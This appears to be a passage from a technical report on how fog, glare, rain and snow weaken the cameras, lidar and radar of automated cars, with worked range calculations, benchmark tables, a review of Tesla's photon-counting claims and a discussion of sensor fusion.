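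The droplets also scatter headlamp light back toward the camera, most strongly from the first few metres. *Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes the Tyndall effect, the scattering that makes a beam of light visible from the side in fog or haze. High beams usually make this worse because they brighten the fog more than the road. Oncoming headlamps add broad halos that can hide lane markings and pedestrians beside the road.

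### From a poor image to a perception failure

A neural network detects objects from learned patterns such as edges, outlines, and the dark area under a car. As contrast falls, these patterns weaken and the network's score for a car drops. Once the score is below a set threshold, the software no longer reports the car.

Objects that the software still detects may be in the wrong place. Software that infers distance from apparent size uses

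distance = f · W / w

where W is the car's true width, w its width in pixels and f the focal length in pixels, about 537 for the camera in the table. At 50 metres the car is 19 pixels wide. If fog blurs its edges and the measured width is two pixels too small, the estimate becomes 56 metres. At 100 metres the same error gives 126 metres. Networks use other cues as well, but many of those also depend on clear edges and texture. Because the software may derive speed from changes in distance, errors that vary between frames can also make a stopped car appear to move.

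Tracking software links detections over time and can bridge short gaps. If a gap lasts too long, it drops the object and may need several detections in a row to start tracking it again. If it needs three, and each frame independently has a 62% chance of detection, it succeeds in 24% of attempts. At 25% per frame, it succeeds in fewer than 2%. Real frames aren't independent, because the same fog or glare affects one after another, so tracking can't be expected to make up for a lasting loss of detections. *PaniCar* found that footage of emergency-vehicle lights disrupted object detectors and that adding trackers did not solve the problem. NHTSA's finding that FSD lost track of vehicles ahead, or never detected them, fits this pattern, though it doesn't establish which stage of the software failed.

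The network's confidence scores also do not reliably reveal the problem. A score of 0.9 should mean that about nine in ten such detections are correct, but that holds only for images similar to those used in training. On a washed-out image, the network may still assign high scores to the few objects it finds, or to a shape it has misidentified. An object it misses entirely gets no score at all. A planner that looks only at the reported objects could therefore receive a few high-scoring detections while many cars on the road go undetected.

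### Measured losses in simulated fog

The most useful recent figures come from simulation, where researchers can show a detector the same scene with and without fog. In *FogDrive*, Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026) recorded 666 short drives in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, half by day and half by night. They used Koschmieder's law to add fog to each camera image at three densities, with an MOR of about 165, 100 or 50 metres, and tested YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, on 7,188 images at each density.

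The main score, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 1 and reflects both missed vehicles and false detections. A detection counts as correct only if its box overlaps the true one well enough. The table compares a detector trained on clear images, the same detector with software that removes haze first (the dark channel prior, a 2009 method), and separate detectors, each trained on one density of fog.

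| Test images | Trained on clear images | With haze removal | Trained on fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.692 | – | – |
| MOR 165 m | 0.561 | 0.627 | 0.693 |
| MOR 100 m | 0.459 | 0.557 | 0.716 |
| MOR 50 m | 0.272 | 0.438 | 0.647 |

Without any correction, the detector lost 19% of its score in the lightest fog and 61% in the densest. Most of the loss came from missed vehicles. The share of vehicles it found fell from 62% in clear air to 25% in the densest fog. The share of its detections that were correct fell much less, from 81% to 69%, and rose slightly in the lightest fog. Someone who checked only its detections in the lightest fog would not have noticed that it was missing about a tenth of the vehicles it had found in clear air.

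Training on fog recovered nearly all of the loss in the two lighter fogs and most of it in the densest. This is encouraging for cameras because it means the standard detector had failed to use much of the information still in the image. At an MOR of 100 metres, the fog-trained detector outperformed the clear-weather one. Panwar and colleagues attribute this to the fog hiding distracting background while leaving the vehicles detectable, as all of them were within 100 metres. They judged that vehicles between 50 and 100 metres away could no longer be resolved in the densest fog.

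Haze removal recovered less. A modern neural network that the researchers tuned on their own fog images produced pictures much closer to the clear originals than the 2009 method did, but detection was no better overall. Haze removal can restore the appearance of objects the camera still captured through the fog, but it can't recover a car whose contrast has fallen below the noise.

The detector would probably do worse in a real car than in this test. The simulated fog is uniform, and the formula leaves out the glow of headlamps in fog. The test also covers only four-wheeled vehicles, so it does not measure whether the detector would find a pedestrian. Panwar and colleagues advise checking any result against real measurements.

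Work with real fog suggests that the benefits of simulated training carry over only partly. In *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, Mohamed and Huang (2026) added artificial fog to 270,000 real images from Waymo's public dataset, trained detectors on them and then retrained these on real fog. With the usual settings, the detectors performed worse than those trained on real fog alone. With a tenfold higher learning rate, the artificial fog helped, but by at most 0.0117 on the same kind of 0-to-1 score. Real footage remains scarce because fog is unpredictable and keeps traffic off the road.

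### Measured losses in glare

There is less evidence on glare. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes tests in CARLA that changed one condition at a time, including the sun's direction and height. The tests placed the sun 10 degrees below the horizon or 23 or 57 degrees above it, so none reproduced the conditions of the fatal crash near Rimrock, when the sun was a degree or two above the horizon.

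*Reliability-Guided Depth Fusion for Glare-Resilient Navigation Costmaps* (2026) reports results at three levels of glare for a system that combined depth measurements into a map of obstacles and free space, then planned a route through it. With a standard method of building the map, the results got much worse as the glare increased.

| Glare level | Successful trips | False obstacle rate | Emergency stops per 10 m |
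|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 100% | 0.9% | 0.12 |
| Middle | 81.5% | 16.8% | 2.35 |
| Highest | 28.6% | 43.2% | 6.84 |

In these tests, glare caused phantom obstacles, whereas fog had caused missed vehicles. When the software gave less weight to unreliable depth measurements, 91.4% of trips succeeded even at the highest glare level, though emergency stops were still about eight times as frequent as at the lowest. The researchers counted stops per 10 metres, so the figures seem to describe a small robot rather than a car and should not be applied to road traffic. They do show that glare can make a vehicle brake when nothing is there. If designers respond by making the software ignore doubtful measurements, it may miss a real obstacle.

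### Can direct photon counting remove glare?

On Tesla's earnings call in April 2025, an analyst asked how a camera-only system would cope with sun glare, fog and dust. Elon Musk replied that glare "does not blind the camera", according to the transcript in Rev's *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). He said the usual image processing washes out the picture and adds noise, and that Tesla bypasses it with "direct photon count". He also said Tesla's cars can drive almost straight at the sun and their cameras can see slightly better in fog than the average person, but he did not address dust.

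Despite the name, the method as Musk described it seems to feed the sensor's raw readings to the neural network. Normally an image signal processor first turns these into a picture for human viewers by reducing noise, adjusting colours and compressing the range of brightness, often to 256 levels per colour. A 10-bit raw reading has 1,024 levels. If a car differs from a bright road by only three raw levels, the compression may give both the same value, but a network that receives the raw data can still use the difference.

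The idea is therefore sound for processing losses. It also means that a washed-out video clip doesn't prove that the network had no usable information. The haze-removal results in *FogDrive* support the general point that how good a picture looks to a person is a poor guide to how useful it is to a detector.

Tesla published a few figures for the method in its January 2022 release notes for FSD Beta 10.9, which Electrek reproduced. It reported that its network for static objects had switched from 8-bit processed images to 10-bit photon counts, and that the share of objects found improved by 3.9% and the share of correct detections by 1.7%. These gains are useful but small for a change said to let a car drive into the sun, and they are averages with no separate result for glare.

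Raw data can't restore detail that the sensor failed to capture. A saturated pixel is at its maximum value in the raw data too, and only a shorter exposure or a sensor with a wider dynamic range can prevent saturation. Mud on the lens blocks light from reaching the sensor at all.

Stray light adds noise to an image. Software could in principle estimate the veil of light and subtract it, but not the noise. Suppose a pixel collects 110 electrons from the road and its neighbour collects 100 from a car. The difference of 10 is about as large as the random variation in each count. If stray light adds 10,000 electrons to each pixel, the difference is still 10, but the variation is now about 100. To detect the car as reliably as before, the software would have to average roughly 100 times as many pixels or frames. Airlight, the light that fog scatters into the camera, has the same effect. Using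 raw data may preserve a faint difference that processing would have erased, but it can't undo the scattering.

Earlier on the call, Musk said that cameras with neural networks have "the same strengths and weaknesses" as eyes and brains. That also fits poorly with the claim, because low sun is one of the best-known weaknesses of human sight.

Tesla also moved its object detection network to photon-count video and retrained it with special emphasis on low visibility, according to release notes reproduced in Tesla Oracle's *Tesla releases FSD Beta 10.69.3 (2022.36.15) with a long list of improvements* (2022). That was in November 2022, a year before the Rimrock crash. If the car in that crash had this version or a later one, raw data did not prevent the collision. The car may have had an older version, or Tesla may have improved the method since.

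In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA asks which hardware and FSD versions use direct photon counting, when Tesla deployed it, and whether it eliminates glare or only reduces it. It also asks whether Tesla changed its degradation-detection thresholds because of photon counting. If Tesla overestimated how well the cameras now work in glare, it could have set the software to warn drivers too rarely.

In a footnote to its definition of reduced visibility, NHTSA notes that exposure compensation may deal with light shining into a camera. Glare that a car can clear this way falls outside the definition, so whether the compensation works also affects which crashes count.

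Tesla submitted a presentation on direct photon counting to NHTSA on July 22, 2025. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) mentions that the presentation includes data points captured in low visibility. Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked material secret, arguing that its release would help competitors. As of early December 2026, no public test results let outsiders check Tesla's claim. The most useful result would be a comparison of how far away the same car detects a stopped vehicle against a low sun when using processed images and when using raw data.

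## Estimating what lidar and radar lose in fog, rain, spray and snow

Lidar and radar send out their own light or radio waves, so they work in the dark, and low sun affects them much less than it affects a camera. But their signals pass through the weather twice, out and back, so fog severely shortens lidar's range. Fog affects radar very little, but heavy rain and water on the radar's cover affect it more.

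### The lidar range equation

A laser beam is so narrow that a car ahead usually catches all of it. The car's surface then scatters the light in every direction, and the share that enters the receiver falls with the square of the distance R. Fog removes more light on both legs of the trip. The received power P is therefore

P = K · ρ · e^(−2σR) / R²

where ρ is the fraction of the light that the surface reflects, σ is the extinction coefficient, and K is a constant that depends on the laser and the receiver. Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2021), in *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection*, derive this relation for a solid object and set σ to zero in clear air.

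Suppose a lidar can just detect an object at distance R₀ in clear air. In fog, it can just detect the same object at the distance R where the echo is equally strong, so

R · e^(σR) = R₀

No simple formula gives R, but it can be found by trial and error on a calculator. The table starts from a clear-air range of 200 metres for a dark surface that reflects 10% of the light, which *Advances in LiDAR Hardware Technology* gives as the typical upper limit for 905-nanometre lidars. The last column is for a white surface that reflects 90%, whose echo is nine times as strong, so in theory the lidar could detect it at 600 metres in clear air.

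| MOR | Range, dark surface | Range, white surface |
|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 200 m | 600 m |
| 1,000 m | 134 m | 268 m |
| 200 m | 70 m | 112 m |
| 100 m | 48 m | 71 m |
| 50 m | 31 m | 44 m |

At an MOR of 200 metres, which is not especially thick fog, the lidar loses almost two-thirds of its range. A driver at 105 km/h needs about 105 metres to stop, so at that speed the lidar would detect a dark, stopped car too late.

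More laser power adds little range in dense fog because the exponential term dominates. A ninefold increase has the same effect as painting the dark car white, and at an MOR of 50 metres it adds only 13 metres. At that MOR, each additional metre weakens the echo by another 11%, in addition to the loss from the light spreading out.

The calculation assumes uniform fog, a clean sensor window and an object that fills the beam. It also assumes that fog weakens the laser as much as it weakens visible light, so σ equals 3/MOR. Mohamed and Huang use the same value to add fog to lidar data. The calculation further assumes that the lidar can detect echoes as faint in fog as in clear air, which is optimistic because fog produces echoes too.

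Short, dense patches matter as much as widespread fog. In the camera example, objects behind the 20-metre dust cloud kept 14% of their contrast. A lidar pulse crosses the cloud twice, so the echo from an object behind it is only about 2% as strong as in clear air.

### Early echoes and phantom objects

A lidar pulse first meets the fog just in front of the sensor. The droplets there reflect very little light, but their echoes are strengthened by being so close. Echo strength falls with the square of distance, so for equal reflectivity, fog 3 metres away would return an echo 100 times stronger than a car 30 metres away. At an MOR of 100 metres, extinction weakens the car's echo by another factor of five relative to the fog's. A typical pulse also lasts 10 to 20 nanoseconds, so echoes from 1.5 to 3 metres of fog overlap and add up.

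In thick fog this combined echo can be stronger than the car's, as Hahner and colleagues calculated in an example with an object at 30 metres. A lidar that reports only the strongest echo would then place a false point a few metres ahead and miss the object.

False points are most common where no solid surface is near. In a real foggy scene from Hahner and colleagues, a hillside on the left of the road returned echoes stronger than the fog's, while false points filled the open ground on the right. Beams that travel level along an empty road are therefore especially likely to produce false points.

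The number and position of false points vary widely between products. Linnhoff, Hofrichter and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Influence of Environmental Conditions on Automotive Lidar Sensors*, left three lidars outdoors at an airfield in Darmstadt, Germany, for six months. The table gives the range of distances that contained 95% of the false points.

| Lidar | Fog | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
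| Blickfeld Cube 1 | 3 to 10 m | 3 to 14 m | Too little data |
| Ouster OS1 | 0.2 to 0.5 m | 0.2 to 2.5 m | 0.2 to 2.5 m |
| Velodyne VLP16 | Almost none | 0.5 to 18 m | 0.5 to 11 m |

All three sensors use similar wavelengths, so Linnhoff and colleagues attribute the differences largely to the manufacturers' signal processing. Software can safely discard a point 0.4 metres from the sensor, because no other car fits there, but a point at 15 metres is harder to dismiss. In rain of 59 millimetres per hour, more than a fifth of the Blickfeld beams aimed at empty air returned a false point.

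Lidar points from spray are more likely than those from fog to look like another vehicle, because the cloud behind a truck's wheels is a few metres across, has a fairly sharp edge and moves with the truck. Powdery snow thrown up by a vehicle behaves similarly. In cold air, exhaust also condenses into a dense cloud, often directly behind a car waiting at a traffic light.

Falling snow mostly produces scattered single false points, and their number depends on more than the snowfall rate. In Darmstadt, the ratio of false points to measured snowfall differed between days by a factor of about 20, possibly because the flakes differed in size and wetness.

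Direct sun also produced false points in two of the three lidars, nearly all within three degrees of the sun's position and at every distance the sensor could report. Sunlight reflected off a car caused them too. The Ouster was unaffected, so immunity to glare varies by product and a buyer should test for it.

### Measured lidar ranges

Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter (2019), in *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog*, tested four lidars from Velodyne and Ibeo in a fog chamber in Clermont-Ferrand, France. The chamber held a car, mannequins, a traffic sign and other roadside objects. A person moved a half-metre-square panel along the chamber to find how far away each lidar could still detect it.

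When visibility was below 40 metres, every lidar lost the panel at less than 25 metres, even though the panel reflected 90% of the light. At about 13 metres of visibility, the fog produced a cloud of false points around each sensor. The two Ibeo models could detect the car's number plate and the traffic sign once visibility reached 24 metres, and every object in the chamber once it reached 36 metres. The Velodyne models still had difficulty with the more distant objects at 36 metres of visibility.

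These results agree well with the range equation. Velodyne specified a range of 120 metres for a surface that reflects 80%, so the equation predicts that the lidar will lose the white panel at about 23 metres when the MOR is 40 metres. For a dark object with a specified clear-air range of 50 metres, it predicts 16 metres.

The panel may have been easier to detect than a real car because it was wet and always faced the sensors, so it reflected some light straight back like a mirror. The chamber was also too short to measure longer ranges in lighter fog. In *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?*, Li, Duthon and colleagues (2020) later used the same facility to train a model that predicts the lowest visibility at which one type of lidar can still measure a distance.

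The four lidars are old, but newer models also lose points in rain and fog. Sezgin, Vriesman and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, tested an Ouster lidar with 128 scan lines in a hall with artificial rain and fog. In dry air it recorded about 14,000 ground points in an area of roughly 20 by 4 metres. Rain reduced this to about 8,000, partly because puddles deflected the beams, and fog with a visibility of about 8 metres reduced it to 2,000. Few automated cars would be allowed to drive in fog that thick, so the fog result is an extreme case.

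The outdoor tests in Darmstadt covered more ordinary weather, using panels placed 50, 58 and 66 metres away that reflected 50% of the light. In rain, all three lidars began to lose points on the panels at about 10 millimetres per hour. The Velodyne lost all the panels at about 50 millimetres per hour, while the other two lost only the farthest panel, at about 70 millimetres per hour.

The fog results are harder to explain. Detection of the panels dropped quickly once visibility fell to around 2,000 metres, although the range equation predicts that such thin fog removes only 18% of the echo from 66 metres. Even in clear air, the echo from that distance may have been only just strong enough for the lidars to detect. The fog may also have been thicker between the lidars and the panels than at the visibility meter, which pointed in the opposite direction and reported only once a minute.

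### Recovering hidden echoes and removing false points

Many lidars can report two or three echoes per pulse. If the first comes from fog, a later one may come from a car behind the fog. In the French fog chamber, the last echo matched the true scene better than the strongest one. But extra echoes and adjusted noise settings together added only a few metres of range. In Darmstadt, the Blickfeld lidar's second echo detected the panels in fewer than 0.3% of attempts in fog.

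Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues (2026), in *Fog-FWL*, measured how often the echo from the true surface is missing from the echoes a lidar reports. They placed one to three vehicles 10 to 20 metres from a lidar in a car park and filled the space between with machine-made fog. For each pulse, the lidar saved the full record of returning light (the waveform), which commercial lidars normally reduce to a few peaks. The researchers then checked whether the true surface was among the strongest peaks.

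| Average strength of the vehicle's echo, compared with clear air | Among the two strongest peaks | Among the three strongest peaks |
|---|---|---|
| At least 70% | 79.7% | 87.1% |
| 40 to 70% | 53.4% | 65.8% |
| Below 40% | 25.5% | 34.9% |

In the worst fog, the true surface gave the strongest peak for only 11.6% of beams. A lidar that reports a single echo would have missed almost nine-tenths of the surface of a car less than 20 metres away.

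The waveform may still contain some of the missing echoes, and software could in principle look for them. Ikeda and colleagues provide data for developing such software but have not yet reported how much it recovers. The amount of data is an obstacle, since each frame contains about 143 million values. As with cameras, no processing can reliably recover a signal weaker than the noise.

Filters address the opposite problem by deleting points that seem to come from weather. A common type removes any point with too few neighbours nearby, on the assumption that snowflakes produce more isolated points than solid surfaces do. This works well close to the car, but distant objects also produce isolated points, which the filter can delete by mistake.

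If a lidar's beams are 0.18 degrees apart horizontally and 0.35 degrees vertically, a pedestrian half a metre wide and 1.7 metres tall returns about 110 points at 20 metres. At 100 metres, the beams are 31 centimetres apart horizontally and 61 centimetres vertically, so the pedestrian returns only four or five points. A snow filter that keeps only points with at least three neighbours within 30 centimetres would delete all of them. Designers can make the search radius grow with distance, but the filter then removes less snow.

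Other filters delete weak echoes. These filters can also remove real objects, because a dark, wet car in fog returns a weak echo. Bijelic and colleagues found that a high noise threshold discarded many points, and suggested a threshold that varies with distance. *Application of Laser Systems for Detection and Ranging* describes a system that used radar data to reject lidar echoes from dust. A second sensor can help distinguish dust from a solid object, but only if it reliably detects the solid object. Evaluations of a filter should therefore measure how many pedestrians and cars it deletes, as well as how clean its output looks.

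### Wavelength, wet surfaces and the sensor window

Most car lidars use a wavelength of either 905 or 1550 nanometres. Light at 1550 nanometres is safer for the eye, so manufacturers can use a more powerful laser, but it needs more expensive detectors. There is little reason to expect the longer wavelength to penetrate fog better, because both wavelengths are shorter than most fog droplets are wide.

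Comparisons mostly favour 905 nanometre lidar in wet weather. *Polarisation multiplexing ring-cavity fibre laser for dual-comb generation* (2025) cites measurements of a 905 nanometre module reaching up to 60% farther in fog than a 1550 nanometre one. The result depends on each module's power and detector, so it doesn't settle which wavelength is better. Bijelic and colleagues recommended developing lidars at the longer wavelengths because eye-safety limits had restricted the 905 nanometre models. The range equation suggests that the extra power allowed at longer wavelengths would help most in light fog.

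Water on surfaces makes a clearer difference. A film half a millimetre thick absorbs more than a third of the light at 1550 nanometres in one pass, but less than 1% at 905 nanometres. Water also darkens rough materials such as cloth and asphalt, and makes smooth surfaces more mirror-like, so a beam that strikes at an angle reflects away from the sensor. If wetness halves the reflectivity of the dark car in the first table, the lidar's range falls from 200 to 141 metres in clear air, and from 70 to 59 metres at an MOR of 200 metres.

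Drops on the sensor's window bend or scatter the beam before it leaves the car, and ice and packed snow can block it completely. The Darmstadt lidars stood under a small roof that kept most rain and snow off their windows, so those results omit much of what happens on a moving car.

Some newer lidars, called FMCW lidars, send a continuous beam with a changing frequency instead of pulses. They measure the speed of each point directly and are largely unaffected by sunlight. *AevaScenes* (2026), a dataset recorded with such sensors, lists minimal degradation in fog among their advantages. But their light still crosses the fog twice, so the exponential loss remains. Speed measurements could help distinguish a moving car from fog but would be less useful for a stopped one, because fog and a stopped car both approach the sensor at nearly the speed of the vehicle carrying it.

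### Radar in fog and rain

Panwar and colleagues note that fog droplets measure about 1 to 40 micrometres across. A car radar's 4-millimetre waves are at least 100 times longer, and particles that much smaller than a wave scatter very little of it. They therefore left the radar data unchanged in their simulated fog.

A loss of 3 decibels (dB) halves a signal's power, 10 dB leaves a tenth and 20 dB leaves a hundredth. In thick fog with an MOR of 50 metres, the ITU's method for fog gives a loss of less than 2 dB per kilometre for radar at 77 gigahertz. The lidar loses about 260 dB per kilometre in the same fog.

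Rain is worse for radar because large raindrops are nearly as wide as the wave is long. ITU's *Specific attenuation model for rain for use in prediction methods* (2005) gives the loss γ in dB per kilometre as

γ = k · r^α

where r is the rain rate in millimetres per hour. At 77 gigahertz, k is about 1.13 and α about 0.71, with slight differences between horizontally and vertically polarised waves. The table applies the formula to a radar that can just detect an object at 200 metres in dry air. A radar beam is usually much wider than the object and spreads on both legs, so its echo falls with the fourth power of distance.

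| Rain rate | Loss per km | Loss over 200 m and back | Range in this rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0 dB | 0 dB | 200 m |
| 25 mm/h | 11 dB | 4.5 dB | 160 m |
| 50 mm/h | 18 dB | 7 dB | 145 m |
| 100 mm/h | 30 dB | 12 dB | 130 m |

Even in a cloudburst, the radar in this example keeps about two-thirds of its range. Snow usually reduces the range less. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) estimates that the signal loses about 6 dB per kilometre in snowfall equivalent to 10 millimetres of water per hour, conditions in which a person can see less than 100 metres. Wet snow weakens the signal more than dry snow.

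Outdoor measurements suggest that the ITU formula doesn't account for all of the signal lost in rain. *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision* reports a storm on October 20, 2022, with rain of over 100 millimetres per hour and some hail. The echo from a target 175 metres away fell by 20 dB and almost vanished, while the formula predicts a loss of about 10 dB over that distance. The echo also took time to recover after the rain, which suggests that water left on the target and the sensor's window added to the loss. Hail may have contributed as well.

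Laboratory tests support the suspicion about water. In *Effects of Dust and Moisture Surface Contaminants on Automotive Radar Sensor Frequencies*, 3 millilitres of water on a cover plate caused a loss of more than 20 dB where the water was thickest. The plate lay flat, so water could pool on it, whereas the upright cover on a car sheds most of it. Smaller losses still matter, because the signal passes through the cover twice. *Car Bumper Effects in ADAS Sensors at Automotive Radar Frequencies* calculates that a bumper with a loss of 1.25 dB shortens a 250-metre range by 33.5 metres, or 13%.

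Ice on a radar's cover is much less harmful than liquid water. *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (2021) cites research that found no effect from a layer of ice and little or none from fog or dust in the air. Melting ice is more harmful because it leaves a film of water on the cover, so a heater that melts the ice without clearing the water could temporarily make reception worse.

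Rain also creates false radar detections. In tests by Sezgin and colleagues, drops produced detections up to 5 metres from the radar in rain of 16 millimetres per hour, and up to 11 metres at 98. The radar still detected many points on the approaching test car, though fewer in heavy rain. The test area was only 20 metres long, so the results don't show how well radar detects a car 150 metres away in such rain. Spray from the road can also cause false detections.

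### Why radar misses stopped cars

Radar penetrates fog well, but it gives only a coarse picture. The smallest angle it can resolve is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. For a 4 millimetre wave and a 10 centimetre antenna, this is 0.04 radians, or 2.3 degrees. At 100 metres, that angle spans 4 metres, slightly more than the width of a typical motorway lane. The radar may therefore measure an object's distance to within half a metre but not show which lane it is in.

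Radar measures speed directly, which usually solves this problem for moving traffic. But a stopped car approaches the radar at nearly the same speed as every barrier, sign and bridge in view.

A roadside object approaches slightly more slowly than an object straight ahead because of its angle to the car, but the difference is often too small to use. If an automated car travels at 30 metres a second toward a stopped car 100 metres ahead, with a sign 4 metres to one side, the stopped car approaches at 30 metres a second and the sign at 29.976. A radar that can only distinguish speeds at least 0.06 metres a second apart could not separate the two. Raindrops are also hard to separate by speed because they approach at about the same speed as the stationary surroundings.

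Basic car radar also measures height poorly, so a road sign or bridge overhead can look like a stopped truck. Designers of driver-assistance systems have often suppressed echoes from stationary objects to avoid braking for bridges, but this makes the software more likely to ignore a stopped car. That is a serious limitation in fog, when the cameras may also miss the car.

### What imaging radar changes

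Imaging radar, also called 4D radar, measures height as well as distance, horizontal angle and speed. It achieves finer angular resolution by combining many transmitting and receiving antennas. With 12 transmitters and 16 receivers, for example, software can treat the 192 pairs as one much larger array. At a resolution of one degree, the radar can separate objects about 1.7 metres apart at a distance of 100 metres. This is enough to distinguish many cars from roadside objects, but it is several times coarser than a good lidar.

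In *K-Radar*, Paek, Kong and Wijaya (2022) collected 35,000 frames on South Korean roads with an imaging radar, lidars and cameras. They trained two similar neural networks to find cars, one on the radar data and one on the lidar data. Height information alone raised the radar network's score by about seven points out of 100.

The table gives average precision, the same kind of score as in the camera tests in simulated fog, but on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column shows results for a newer radar network, tested on the same dataset in *RADE-Net* (Leitgeb, Puchleitner and colleagues, 2026).

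| Weather | Radar, 2022 | Lidar, 2022 | Radar, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 49.9 | 52.3 | 60.7 |
| Fog | 52.8 | 42.2 | 85.4 |
| Rain | 42.0 | 44.5 | 55.4 |
| Sleet | 41.5 | 22.7 | 63.6 |
| Light snow | 50.6 | 40.6 | 68.6 |
| Heavy snow | 44.5 | 29.7 | 67.6 |

In the 2022 comparison, the lidar network did slightly better in normal weather and rain, and the radar network did much better in sleet and heavy snow. Paek and colleagues attribute the lidar's losses in those conditions to frost and snow on the front of the sensor, where a thick layer built up within five minutes of driving in heavy snow. A heated or wiped window might therefore remove much of the difference, though it would not help with losses caused by snow in the air.

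Leitgeb and colleagues attribute the better radar scores in bad weather to differences in where the labelled cars were, so the high scores in fog do not show that fog improves radar. The fog recordings were all made by day, on mountain roads or at the roadside, while many of the normal ones came from cities and highways, some of them at night. The dataset also describes fog only in words, without a measured visibility, so nobody can use these scores to estimate radar range at a given MOR.

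The labels may favour radar slightly. When bad weather hid a car from the lidar, the annotators marked its position using the radar image and a dashboard camera. A car that the radar also missed was less likely to be labelled, and failing to detect an unlabelled car does not lower a network's score.

The scoring was also lenient. A detection counted if its box overlapped the true one by at least 30%, measured as the shared volume divided by the combined volume. When Leitgeb and colleagues required 50%, their overall score fell from 64.1 to 39.0. Their test area extended only 72 metres ahead and 6.4 metres to either side, so the results are of little use for judging detection at highway distances.

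Detection is still weakest for small road users. A version of the 2026 network trained on several types of object scored 5.4 for pedestrians and 1.5 for bicycles, compared with 57 for cars. A car that relied on this radar alone in fog would detect many cars but very few pedestrians. People and bicycles reflect radio waves weakly, and stronger echoes from larger objects can hide them. The dataset also contains few examples of them, so more training data may help.

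Computing time is another concern. The full radar record is about 260 megabytes per frame, which Leitgeb and colleagues reduced to 21 megabytes before their network processed it. The reduction took 1.1 seconds per frame, during which a car at 105 km/h travels 32 metres, but they had not yet optimised it for use in a moving car.

### Thermal cameras

Thermal cameras detect the infrared radiation that objects emit because of their temperature, usually at wavelengths of 8 to 14 micrometres. They work without headlamps, and glare from oncoming lights barely affects them. Pedestrians stand out clearly on a cold night, so these cameras are a useful complement to radar, which detects people poorly.

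Their advantage in fog depends on droplet size. Thermal radiation passes through haze and thin fog better than visible light does, because many of the droplets are smaller than its wavelength. Dense fog often contains droplets of 10 micrometres or more, which also scatter thermal radiation strongly. A range measured in one fog may therefore not apply to another with the same MOR.

Rain brings wet surfaces to similar temperatures, which reduces contrast in a thermal camera's image. A car that has been parked for hours may also be no warmer than the road. Ordinary glass blocks thermal radiation, so the camera has to be mounted outside the windscreen, where water and dirt can reach its lens.

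## Choosing the sensors: cameras alone or several kinds together

Fog removes most of a lidar's range and a camera's contrast but hardly affects radar. Low sun can disable a camera but doesn't affect radar. Adding a second kind of sensor should therefore help, but how much depends on how the software combines the data and how often the sensors fail at the same time. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021, arguing that the radar did more harm than good. NHTSA is now asking about that decision.

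### Ways to combine sensors

In early fusion, the software combines the raw measurements before it looks for objects. It might project each lidar point onto the camera image, so that a pixel has a distance as well as a colour. The software may then detect a car from a dim outline and a weak echo at the same spot, even if neither would be enough alone. But the sensors must be aligned very precisely, and bad data from one of them affects every later step.

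In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the software matches the finished lists of objects. For example, it might match a car detected by the camera at 56 metres with an object detected by the radar at 50 metres. Engineers can test each detector separately, and a failed sensor leaves the other lists intact. But each detector has already discarded everything below its threshold, so the software cannot combine two weak signals from the same car.

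Many recent research systems combine learned features, a stage between raw sensor data and lists of detected objects. One neural network per sensor turns that sensor's data into a grid of the road seen from above, in which each cell holds numbers that describe what is there. Another network detects objects from the combined grids. This keeps more information than combining lists does, but makes it harder to trace a mistake to one sensor.

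At any of these stages, the software needs an estimate of how well each sensor is working at that moment. Suppose there is a 50% chance of an obstacle ahead, and radar then reports one. If the radar detects 90% of real obstacles and gives a false report on 10% of empty roads, its report raises the chance to 90%. Now suppose the camera detects nothing. If it misses only 5% of obstacles in clear air, the chance falls to about 31%. In fog so thick that the camera misses 75%, as the detector in *FogDrive* did in the densest simulated fog, the chance only falls to about 87%. Software that still used the clear-air figure in that fog would give the camera too much weight and put the chance at about 31%.

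### Tests in real fog and snow

Palladin, Dietze and colleagues (2025), in *SAMFusion*, combined an ordinary camera, lidar, radar and a gated camera. A gated camera sends out infrared flashes and opens its shutter only after the light reflected by nearby fog has come back, so it records much less of that light. The researchers used about 13,000 labelled scenes from northern Europe and compared their system with four published ones that use only a camera and lidar. The table gives average precision for pedestrians, from 0 to 100.

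| Weather and distance | Best camera-lidar system | All four sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Fog, 0 to 30 m | 79.3 | 83.2 |
| Fog, 30 to 50 m | 58.4 | 67.0 |
| Fog, 50 to 80 m | 17.1 | 34.3 |
| Snow, 0 to 30 m | 76.2 | 87.4 |
| Snow, 30 to 50 m | 66.8 | 80.5 |
| Snow, 50 to 80 m | 25.8 | 41.5 |

The extra sensors helped most at long range, where the score in fog doubled to 34 out of 100, which is still poor. With the reaction time and braking assumed earlier, a driver can stop within 50 metres at speeds up to about 65 km/h, and within 80 metres at up to about 88 km/h. A car at motorway speed therefore can't stop in time for a pedestrian detected only at 50 metres.

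Palladin and colleagues also tested different sets of sensors on all their daytime and night-time scenes, so these figures aren't specific to fog. For pedestrians at 50 to 80 metres, adding radar to the camera and lidar raised the score from 28.6 to 35.0 by day, but only from 20.8 to 21.0 at night. Adding a gated camera too raised the night score to 26.9. The way the software weighted the sensors mattered about as much as which sensors were used. With all four sensors, a learned rule that favours lidar nearby and radar farther away raised the daytime score from 29.5 to 35.6.

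Long-range results for cars in fog barely improved, from 52.3 to 53.0. This is partly because the test ignored cars with fewer than five lidar points, which are the cars another sensor would help most to find. The scoring was also lenient, since a box drawn around a pedestrian had to overlap the true box by only 10%.

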